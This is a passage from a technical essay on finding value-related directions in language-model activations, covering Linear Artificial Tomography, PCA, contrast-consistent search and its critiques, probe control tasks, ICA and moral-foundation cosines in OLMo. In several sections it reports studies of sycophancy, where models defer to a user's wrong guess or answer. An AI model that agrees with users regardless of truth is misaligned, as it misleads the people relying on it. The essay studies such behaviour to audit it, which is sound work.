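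The claim about learning also has a weakness, because Ada-002 is an embedding model, trained to give related texts similar vectors. As with Sentence-BERT, this training may have made pleasantness more prominent than it would be in a model that only predicts the next token.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described a procedure for chat models that they called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. LAT puts each text into a template, collects activations, and applies PCA to differences between them.

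The template depends on what the auditor is looking for. For a concept such as wellbeing, the auditor asks the model to consider how much of the concept a text contains and ends the prompt just before the answer. In the ETHICS experiments, Zou and colleagues asked the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and then began its reply with "The happiness of the scenario is". LAT ordered 81.0 per cent of the pairs correctly. When they gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the scenarios without the template, accuracy fell greatly.

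This differs from the FAR AI result, where ada-002 did best on bare scenarios, probably because ada-002 is an embedding model rather than a chat model. An embedding model summarises the whole text, with or without a question. At the end of a bare scenario, a chat model is predicting the next token, which may have little to do with how happy the narrator is. The template makes happiness relevant to that prediction.

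Zou and colleagues use the term "function" for something the model does, such as lying or acting immorally. For a function, LAT uses two templates with opposite instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be a highly moral person taking actions, the other a highly immoral one, and both present the same scenario as the model's own words. They found that function templates tracked a model's inclination to act immorally better than the concept template for morality did. An auditor who asks the model whether an act is acceptable is therefore likely to get a different direction from one who has the model play an immoral character.

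The second step is to choose where to read the activations. For a concept, Zou and colleagues normally read the last token of the template, just before the answer. For a function, they read every token of the reply, since the model has to carry out the function throughout. For the concept of happiness, they also tried reading the word "happiness". The word appears twice in the template, but in a chat model of this kind only the occurrence after the scenario can reflect the scenario's content. That token gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token did so in the middle and later layers.

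The third step, PCA on differences, needs a correction for functions. If an auditor always subtracts the worse scenario from the better one in the toothbrush and café example, both differences are (0, 2). Because the contrast is perfectly consistent, the differences have no variance, and nothing is left after PCA subtracts their average, which is also (0, 2).

Real differences vary a little, so PCA would still return a component, but it would be the wrong one. Write each difference as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average difference and $e_i$ is how far pair $i$ departs from it. Centring removes $m$, so PCA finds the main direction of the departures. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference:

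$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-})$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations under the two opposite instructions. The toothbrush and café differences become (0, −2) and (0, 2), which average to zero and vary only in pleasantness. In general, the average of the reversed differences is close to zero, and their covariance matrix is approximately

$$C \approx m m^{\top} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

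If $m$ is large compared with the departures, the first component points almost exactly along $m$, which is the difference in means: the average activation under one instruction minus the average under the other. So when the contrast is strong and consistent, LAT for a function gives nearly the same direction as a simple labelled method, with the opposite instructions serving as the labels.

For concepts, Zou and colleagues usually paired texts at random, so the signs of the differences already varied. But random pairing doesn't cancel subject matter. The difference between two independently drawn texts has twice the covariance of a single text, and doubling a matrix leaves its eigenvectors unchanged. So apart from the effect of normalising each difference, PCA on random pairs should find the same directions as PCA on single texts. Pairing helps when the two texts share everything except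 the property of interest, and Zou and colleagues also report better results from pairing in that case.

"Representation Engineering" describes LAT as unsupervised unless otherwise stated, but labels still set the sign of the direction, as in the FAR AI study, and in several experiments they also selected the layer. Most tasks needed only 5 to 128 texts or pairs, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in an activation. In the question-answering experiments, the texts in some small samples happened to share a superficial feature. The first component then picked up that feature, and accuracy could be much lower than average. An auditor working from one small sample should at least repeat the extraction with other samples.

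### What the question adds

When a template ends just before the answer, the activation there may reflect how the model evaluates the scenario, or just the answer it is about to give. Results from Zou and colleagues help to separate the two. They added a misleading sentence in which the user guesses, at random, how happy the scenario is and asks what the model thinks. They then compared LAT, using directions from prompts without that sentence, with asking the model to rate the happiness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Each cell gives accuracy on the ETHICS pairs, in per cent, before and after they added the sentence.

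| Llama 2 chat model | Asking the model | LAT, last token | LAT, "happiness" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 80.3 → 57.7 | 79.2 → 67.8 | 76.5 → 74.6 |
| 13 billion | 78.7 → 66.6 | 80.4 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 76.9 |
| 70 billion | 83.9 → 73.3 | 79.4 → 73.5 | 79.6 → 79.1 |

The user's guess affected the models' answers most, readings from the last token less, and readings from the "happiness" token hardly at all. This suggests that the last token mixes the model's evaluation of the scenario with its preparation of a reply that may defer to the user. Reading from the "happiness" token instead lowered the two smaller models' scores by 2 or 3 points on ordinary prompts, but made the readings much less sensitive to the user's guess.

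Without the misleading sentence, LAT had no clear advantage over asking. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) came to a stronger conclusion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tested several methods of detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. None of these measures a value directly, though harassment and violence come close. With more training data, LAT's performance levelled off below that of asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question and comparing its scores for "yes" and "no". LAT also requires a prompt, so it didn't save computation. Pairing only passages with opposite labels barely improved LAT's performance.

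Tillman and Mossing say that this contradicts the 2023 results, and suggest the reason is that GPT-4o is more capable than Llama 2. The results do conflict on truthfulness, where LAT beat asking the largest Llama 2 model by about 10 points on a test of common misconceptions. They conflict much less on wellbeing, where asking was already ahead for two of the three models in the table above.

They had better results when they kept the question but replaced PCA with a linear probe fitted to labels. Adding the question improved the probe, especially when there were few labelled examples. With enough training data, such probes could also do better than asking the model, by a wide margin for wrong factual answers. Putting the question both before and after the passage worked about as well as putting it only after. When the question comes only after the passage, the passage's activations can't depend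 on it, so the benefit must come from the tokens that follow, where the model can use what it has already computed about the passage to answer.

The choice of layer also had a clear effect, and the best layer was about three-quarters of the way through the model. Averaging activations over all the tokens, after scaling each to length one, did substantially worse than reading the last token alone.

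Asking a question in the prompt also changes what a good result means for an audit of values. If the prompt asks about happiness, a good result shows that the model can work out how happy a scenario is when asked. To find out whether the model registers happiness while summarising a letter or writing code, the auditor has to read activations from those tasks without such a question in the prompt, and should expect a weaker signal.

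### From one component to 119

The utilitarianism pairs in ETHICS are easy cases on which people agreed. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used PCA on harder cases. The researchers assembled 150 requests that someone might make to an AI assistant, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful but mostly borderline. A hundred people in the United States rated how harmful each request was, from 0 to 100.

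Li and colleagues' main analysis explained the ratings with named features. Other AI models scored each request on kinds of harmful action (such as self-harm or criminal activity), harmful effects, and values such as privacy or fairness. A regression that discards unhelpful predictors kept 42 of these features. Li and colleagues then tested how much better they could explain the ratings with activations. They ran the requests through Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, applied PCA and put the components into the same kind of regression.

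| Predictors | Share of activation variance | Variation in ratings explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 named features | n/a | 0.273 |
| First 42 components | 64% | 0.339 |
| 70 components selected from the first 119 | 95% (all 119) | 0.391 |

The variance shares are less impressive than they look, because with 150 requests an even spread would already put 28 per cent of the variance in 42 components and 80 per cent in 119. No single component dominates in the way a moral direction would have to. Going from 42 to 119 components captured another 31 per cent of the activation variance but raised R² by only 0.052, so most of what the added components capture has little to do with harm.

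Li and colleagues conclude that activations predict the ratings only modestly better than the named features, which have the advantage of being understandable. An auditor can see what raises the ratings from a positive weight on "child harm", but would have to work out what component 17 represents before interpreting its weight. The conclusion about prediction seems right as a comparison between two sets of 42 predictors. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues report no test of these regressions on new requests. With only 150 requests, 42 predictors unrelated to harm would by chance explain about 28 per cent of the variance in the requests' average ratings.

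The figure of 0.391 is better treated as an upper bound for this particular way of reading activations, though they call it a practical upper bound for sparse linear models that use activations from the request. They averaged final-layer activations over tokens and asked the model no question about harm. In GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing got better results with an earlier layer, the last token and a question about the property they wanted to detect. Qwen3-4B may well encode more about harm than these 119 components contain. A simple check would be to ask the model about harm in each of the same 150 requests and read the activations at the end of the question.

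## Why the largest component may not be the value

PCA ranks directions by variance, so its first component matches the value an auditor is looking for only if the texts differ more in that value than in anything else the model encodes.

Suppose the value is honesty and four stories have the activations (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The first number is 1 if the narrator is honest and −1 if not. The second depends only on whether the story is set at work or at home. The variances are 1 and 4, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is (0, 1), which accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. On this component the honest stories score 2 and −2, and so do the dishonest ones. Sorting the stories by the sign of their score therefore gets two of the four right, the same as guessing.

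With labels, the auditor can use the difference in means instead. The honest stories average (1, 0) and the dishonest ones (−1, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), which classifies all four stories correctly. The setting cancels because each group contains one story from work and one from home. If the auditor had only the honest story from work and the dishonest one from home, the difference would be (2, 4) and the direction about (0.45, 0.89). An honest story set at home would then score −1.34 and be classified as dishonest. Labels therefore solve the problem only if the irrelevant feature is balanced between the honest and dishonest groups.

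When the texts are well matched, the choice of method hardly matters. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares difference in means with PCA on uncentred paired differences, for 17 concepts in six models. Difference in means scored 0.007 higher on AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). The gap was small because pairing the texts had already removed most of what could have misled PCA.

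A dominant component may not reflect the content of the texts. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, the first component explains about 93 per cent of the variance, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In untrained copies of the model given the same texts, it explains at most 5 per cent. The component is more likely to come from a few tokens with enormous activations than from an important concept, because its share drops to 6 per cent after the model's final normalisation, which rescales each activation. An auditor could easily mistake it for an important concept, though, because training created it. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found that the first token of a sentence and any closing punctuation had activations orders of magnitude larger than other tokens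 in most of the 12 models they studied. An auditor who reads the last token might therefore find a component that mainly separates texts that end with a full stop from texts that don't.

One remedy is to compute many components and use labelled texts to choose one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) keeps 150 components and selects the one on which sentences in two languages differ most, relative to the spread within each language. In the honesty example, this method would select the second component. But one of 150 components may separate the labelled texts well by chance, so the auditor has to test the chosen one on new texts.

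### Choosing a direction by its logic

An auditor without labels could look for something more distinctive than variance. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that truth satisfies logical rules that few other features in a model would. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that satisfies these rules.

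CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between their activations is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. For question $i$, let $p_i^+$ be the probability for the "Yes" text and $p_i^-$ the probability for the "No" text. Training minimises

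$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2\right)$$

The loss uses no labels. Its first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

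Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7 per cent. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompts as that of direct questioning. A direction found on one task often worked on unrelated tasks, which suggests that it represents something more general than the sentiment of film reviews.

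The most attractive result in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* came from a test that put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. An auditor of values would also want a reading that stays stable when the prompt changes the model's answers.

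### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the logical rules don't single out truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero CCS loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. A perfect detector of truth has the same loss.

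A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. For any probe and any division of the questions into two groups, we can replace $p$ with $1 - p$ on every question where the probe disagrees with the division. The new probe reproduces the division and has the same loss, provided that a small asymmetry in the original loss formula is removed.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. Whether a linear probe can express one depends on the activations. To output $h$ on one text and $1 - h$ on the other, the probe needs a direction along which the property shifts the "Yes" and "No" texts opposite ways. A feature that shifts both texts equally cancels out. The theorems therefore left open whether irrelevant features would cause problems in practice.

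Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a review and then called its sentiment positive or negative. CCS and PCA both recovered the sentiment well from these prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent for every unsupervised method. PCA separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in the probe's starting values, and in many of them it separated the prompts perfectly by the added word.

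A real stimulus set would not contain random fruit, so the next test used a more natural addition. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

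Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may simply register whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word, rather than represent Alice's beliefs. Their third experiment partly avoids this problem because Alice never states a view on the text in question. Instead, earlier examples show her giving wrong answers whenever the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies and the correct answers about other topics. PCA mostly identified the correct topic, so these methods don't always pick up a character's opinion.

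A fourth experiment had no planted distraction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a prompt telling the model to take each question literally. Accuracy improved, especially for PCA. An auditor has no principled reason to choose that prompt in advance, and without labels would never learn that it was better.

### What survives the critique

Burns and colleagues' accuracy figures remain valid for the datasets they used, and Farquhar and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary prompts. A probe trained on labels worked well in all the later experiments. Plots of the top three components for the Banana prompts showed both the inserted word and the sentiment, with the word more prominent. So the activations contained the right information, but the unsupervised methods picked out something else.

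Consistency does not prove that a direction represents truth. The consistency requirement also seems to have contributed little to CCS's performance, most of which comes from the paired texts. Emmons, one of the FAR AI researchers, found that PCA on the same pairs was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

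Moral judgement is at least as vulnerable to this problem. Acts can also be judged consistently and confidently by the standards of a Victorian clergyman, a political party or the user. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, because doing so helps predict what people write. An auditor therefore cannot use consistency to determine whose standards a direction represents.

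Later work found the same weakness with less artificial distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, random directions and several ways of prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. On school mathematics problems, they marked one of two solutions at random. When the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. The loss was usually less than five points for extra punctuation and less than two for a change of tense. More prominent distractions presumably did more harm.

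Another test used public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning. The exceptions combined the scores of many principal components, which didn't reliably help elsewhere. Even a probe trained on labels failed, because its labels came from a different, easier task.

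In a test that bears directly on values, they ran a mix of mathematics solutions and claims about what politics ought to be like through the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A sensible truth score would be high for correct solutions, low for incorrect ones and intermediate for the political claims. Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but none gave the political claims clearly less extreme scores. A probe of this kind can therefore give a contested moral claim as high a truth score as a correct mathematics solution.

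The opposite failure occurs when the property isn't prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and didn't tell the model about it. The method identified the preferred poems no better than chance. An auditor looking for one company's code of conduct might have the same trouble, because the code may not correspond to any prominent direction.

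### Checks on a direction

The easiest check is to compare the direction with random ones. Random directions often average above 50 per cent accuracy, because auditors commonly use labels to choose whichever sign gives the better result, so no direction can do worse than guessing. In the honesty example, about 30 per cent of random directions sort all four stories correctly after this choice, and the rest sort half of them correctly. The average is therefore about 65 per cent, while the first principal component gets 50. Beating random directions shows that the method of finding the direction contributed something, but not that the direction represents honesty.

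A probe has a different weakness, which is that it may learn the task itself. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and with only a few hundred texts a linear probe can usually fit any labels at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. They studied ELMo, an early language model, and probes that identify parts of speech. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the words. They call the gap between the real and control accuracies selectivity:

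| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network looks slightly better on the real task, but it learned the meaningless one almost as well. For a moral direction, the auditor could assign each verb a random label and use it for every sentence containing that verb. If the probe predicts these random labels well on new sentences, it can memorise verbs, and this may partly explain good results on the real labels.

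Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe whose 74.48 per cent accuracy on a control task made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested that it was highly selective. Activations contain information about which word is present, and in a control task the word determines the label. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels.

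The random labels should therefore depend on the shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. In a value audit, topic could take the place of position. For example, shuffling the moral labels among stories about money shows whether the probe distinguishes good from bad conduct within that topic.

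Random labels don't reveal whether the words of the texts give the answer away. For that, the auditor trains a classifier on the text alone, usually on how often each word occurs, with extra weight for rare words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both checks for probes that identify which of ten emotions a description expresses:

| Method | Accuracy on new descriptions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
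| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word frequencies only | 54.6% |
| Probe on the model's input vectors | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe looks excellent compared with the shuffled-label baseline, which it beats by 53 points, but it beats the word-frequency baseline by only 9. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that it beats both the text-only classifier and always choosing the most common answer.

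How much activations add to what the words of a text already reveal depends on the property. Sycophantic responses agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word frequencies alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, and probes on activations did better by only 0.01 to 0.08. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from the text, partly because word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly. A small gap leaves open whether the model represents the concept or only the vocabulary, because the words alone are nearly enough to classify these texts. A stricter baseline replaces word counts with vectors from a separate text encoder, which also capture some of the meaning.

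A probe can pass these checks and still depend on the topics it was trained on, so the auditor should also test it on other topics. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains its probes on 450 prompts from one collection and tests them on 2,474 from elsewhere, alongside text-only classifiers trained on the same 450. Testing on new topics will reveal an "honesty" direction that works only on stories about money, but it will miss a direction that tracks something else present with the value in every topic, such as the unpleasantness that tends to accompany wrongdoing.

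### Texts that share their context

The checks above find problems after the auditor has computed a direction. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, tried to prevent them by changing the texts. They wanted a direction for each of Schwartz's ten basic values, and first asked GPT-4o to write examples with and without each value. The texts for "security" were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", while the texts without it were about social matters and policies. A classifier trained on them would have learned to recognise computer security and banking.

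In the improved version, GPT-4o first wrote varied texts that express the value. It then rewrote each one so that the character acts on the opposite value, while the scenario, pronouns and sentence structure stay as close as possible to the original. Jin and colleagues compared the 25 most frequent context words on each side:

| "Security" texts | Words only in texts with the value | Words only in opposite texts | Words in both |
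|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 22 | 22 | 3 |
| Matched context | 8 | 8 | 17 |

"Financial" now appears on both sides, and the words that still differ mostly concern the value itself, such as "safe" and "secure" on one side and "unpredictability" on the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts across all ten values and judged 95 to 99 per cent of them suitable. Jin and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the activations and used its weights, scaled to length one, as the value's direction. They say 100 pairs per value are enough.

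Matching the context makes it much less likely that the direction represents a topic. But the words associated with the value remain, so a text-only classifier would probably still do well by looking for "safe" and "secure". The directions also depend on what GPT-4o treats as the opposite of security, which is a substantive judgement about the value.

Jin and colleagues also checked which output tokens each direction favours in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The list for achievement includes "perseverance" and "Congratulations", and the one for hedonism includes "indulge" and "gourmet". The list for security includes "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing", which may come from the computing sense of "security". Several lists contain fragments of program code with no apparent connection to the value.

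### What the components contain

Fragments of code also appear in components found with PCA. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 200 pairs of prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The model's reply agrees with the user in one prompt and gives the model's own answer in the other. They applied PCA to the differences in activations and kept the first 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

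Chen and colleagues then listed the output tokens favoured by each end of the ten largest components in three models. One end favoured analytical words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". The other favoured a mix of agreement words, such as "indeed" and "sure", and rare code tokens, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". They conclude that the components contain noise as well as sycophancy. Some of the noise may come from how they read the components, because similar tokens appear in Jin and colleagues' lists, even though those lists came from labelled and carefully matched texts.

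Another likely cause is that Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference before applying PCA and, unlike Linear Artificial Tomography, don't reverse the sign of every second pair's difference. Their components therefore show how the pairs differ from one another, both in how strongly the model defers and in the subject of each question. They also keep 100 of at most 199 possible components, which is not very selective.

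Independent component analysis (ICA) is an alternative that doesn't rank directions by variance. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then looks for directions whose scores are as far as possible from a normal distribution. The idea is that a meaningful feature often responds strongly to a few texts and little to the rest, while the scores of a random mixture of many features tend towards a normal distribution.

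In the honesty example, rescaling moves the four stories to the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), so the setting's larger variance no longer matters. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of departure from a normal distribution, is zero for a normal distribution, −2 along either side of the square and −1 along a diagonal. ICA therefore selects the directions parallel to the sides. One is honesty and the other is the setting, but ICA doesn't identify which is which.

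*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Liu and Han first scaled every activation to length one, which limits the influence of the few very large ones. Annotators examined 50 random components from each model and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second annotator tested those labels on new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. ICA also did better than PCA when a probe could use only a few components to classify texts. From this, Liu and Han conclude that departure from the bell curve is a better guide than variance to meaningful directions.

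Most of the labels concern language, such as the word "after" or the format of scientific references. Only a few are close to values, such as one for following and violating rules and one for accusations of bad behaviour. ICA may be less suited to values than to words, because the components that depend on more context tended to be closer to a bell curve, and judging an act usually requires a whole sentence or more. ICA also can't find more components than there are numbers in an activation, so if the model encodes more concepts than that, ICA can't give each one its own direction.

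Both methods look for directions, on the assumption that the individual numbers in an activation have no special meaning. De Varda and colleagues tested that assumption. For each property, they found the single number in a model's activations that correlated best with it, then repeated the search after rotating the activations at random. If the original numbers had no special meaning, rotation would make no difference.

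Rotating the axes made a small difference. One test used human ratings of 13,372 words for how pleasant they are, how exciting or calming they are, and how much control they suggest. The best original numbers correlated with these ratings more strongly than the best rotated ones in 9 of the 12 models, by 0.032 on average. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical" and found that their special status grows during training.

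In all 12 models, however, rotating the activations to fit the properties gave much better results than using the original numbers. Reading one number at a time is therefore a poor substitute for finding a direction, even for a property as prominent as pleasantness. PCA cannot use the special status of the original numbers, because it gives the same scores after any rotation.

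## How several values are arranged relative to one another

A single good-to-bad axis gives each text one score, which can hide a conflict between values. For example, a story in which a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient a painkiller shows care but defies authority. If the first number of an activation measures care and the second measures respect for authority, this story might be at (3, −2), and a story about someone politely holding a door open might be at (0.5, 0.5). On the axis halfway between the two values, (0.71, 0.71), both stories score 0.71, so the auditor can't tell a serious conflict from a small courtesy. Using a separate direction for each value distinguishes them, because the nurse story then scores 3 and −2 while the door story scores 0.5 and 0.5.

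Having a direction for each value also lets the auditor study how the values relate inside the model. For example, if the directions for loyalty and authority were identical, a text could never score high on one and low on the other.

### Comparing directions by their angles

The auditor fits each value's direction separately, either by difference in means or with a linear probe, and then computes the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though it may still come from something other than the values.

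Much depends on which texts the auditor subtracts. Write the average activation of the texts about value $i$ as $n + s + f_i$, where $n$ is the average for neutral texts, $s$ is whatever all the value texts share, and $f_i$ is specific to the value. Suppose that $s$ and all the $f_i$ are at right angles to one another, and that every $f_i$ has the same length. Subtracting the neutral texts leaves $s + f_i$, and the cosine between any two directions is

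$$\frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2 + |f|^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.6 times as long as each $f_i$, the cosine between two values is 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26. If the auditor instead subtracts the average activation over all the value texts, $s$ disappears and every cosine becomes −1/(k − 1) for $k$ values, which is −0.2 for six. The same activations can therefore give positive or negative cosines, depending on what the auditor subtracts.

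### Six foundations in OLMo

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted one linear probe for each of six moral foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open-weight model from the research institute Ai2, with 2,048 numbers in each activation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used hand-written examples to write pairs of sentences, one about the foundation and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation had 32 pairs for training and 8 for testing. Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences.

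The directions had these cosines at layer 7, with an average of 0.26:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.22 | 0.24 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | | |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | |
| Sanctity | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The cosines would all be close to 1 if the model represented only that a text was about morality, and close to 0 if it represented each foundation entirely separately. Reblitz-Richardson calls the pattern in between "integration", meaning distinct directions with a shared component.

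To check whether any six concepts would overlap as much, Reblitz-Richardson fitted probes in the same way for sentiment, register (such as how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between these probes' directions was only 0.013. A further control contrasted six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral statements. The average rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because all six directions then pointed away from those statements. Each moral foundation has its own matched neutral sentences, so the moral probes avoid this problem.

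The shared component is therefore unlikely to come from the method alone, but it may not be moral. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more emotional than their neutral partners, and all six foundations could share this difference. The control included only one emotional concept, sentiment, so it could not show whether six emotional concepts would share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this question open.

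The shared component appears early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training, when the weights were random, to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

### The two groups that the theory predicts

Moral Foundations Theory sorts the foundations into an individualising group, which protects individuals (here care, fairness and liberty), and a binding group, which holds communities together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). If the model's arrangement matched the theory, cosines between foundations in the same group would be higher than cosines between foundations in different groups. At layer 7, the average cosine was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them.

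Reblitz-Richardson tested this difference by comparing the predicted split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. Only ten such splits exist, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have confirmed the groups at the usual threshold of 0.05, however clear they were. But the lowest p-value at any layer was 0.40, so at every layer at least three other splits fitted as well as the predicted one or better.

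The directions are also imprecise, because a probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can separate 64 training sentences in many ways. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs and refitted the probes, the average cosine between the new and original directions was about 0.8 in the middle and later layers. Suppose each fitted direction also had a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors were unrelated. Measured cosines would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times their true values, so a true cosine of 0.41 would be measured as 0.26. This shrinkage can't explain the missing groups, because a measured gap of 0.005 would correspond to a true gap of only 0.008. Random errors in individual cosines could still hide a larger gap.

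Comparing directions computed from different texts gives more reason for caution. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation, which psychologists had already tested on people. Each new direction had a positive cosine with the earlier direction for the same foundation, but the highest was only 0.21, for liberty, and the cosine for authority was 0.07. Directions for different foundations were more alike when they came from the same set of texts, with an average cosine of 0.41 at one layer for the original texts and at least 0.42 at every layer for the vignettes. So the direction for "authority" depended more on which set of texts was used than on the difference between authority and the other foundations. The high cosines within each set are partly an artefact of the shared neutral baseline used in this comparison,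 so the vignettes don't independently confirm that the directions share a specifically moral component.

The study also covered dilemmas like the nurse's, in which two foundations conflict. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a probe to 20 short scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. On average, 9 per cent of the squared length of the probe's direction lay in the plane of the two foundation directions, compared with 4 per cent for planes of unrelated foundations. The model therefore encodes a conflict between two foundations, such as care and authority, partly in terms of those foundations.

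Reblitz-Richardson's suggestion that the remaining 90 per cent or so represents the moral tension itself goes beyond the evidence. Some of it may reflect style, because the dilemmas are small narratives and the other sentences are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson uses this difference to explain why the two sets of directions cluster separately. Part of the remainder must also be noise, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

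### Labelled Reddit posts in fourteen models

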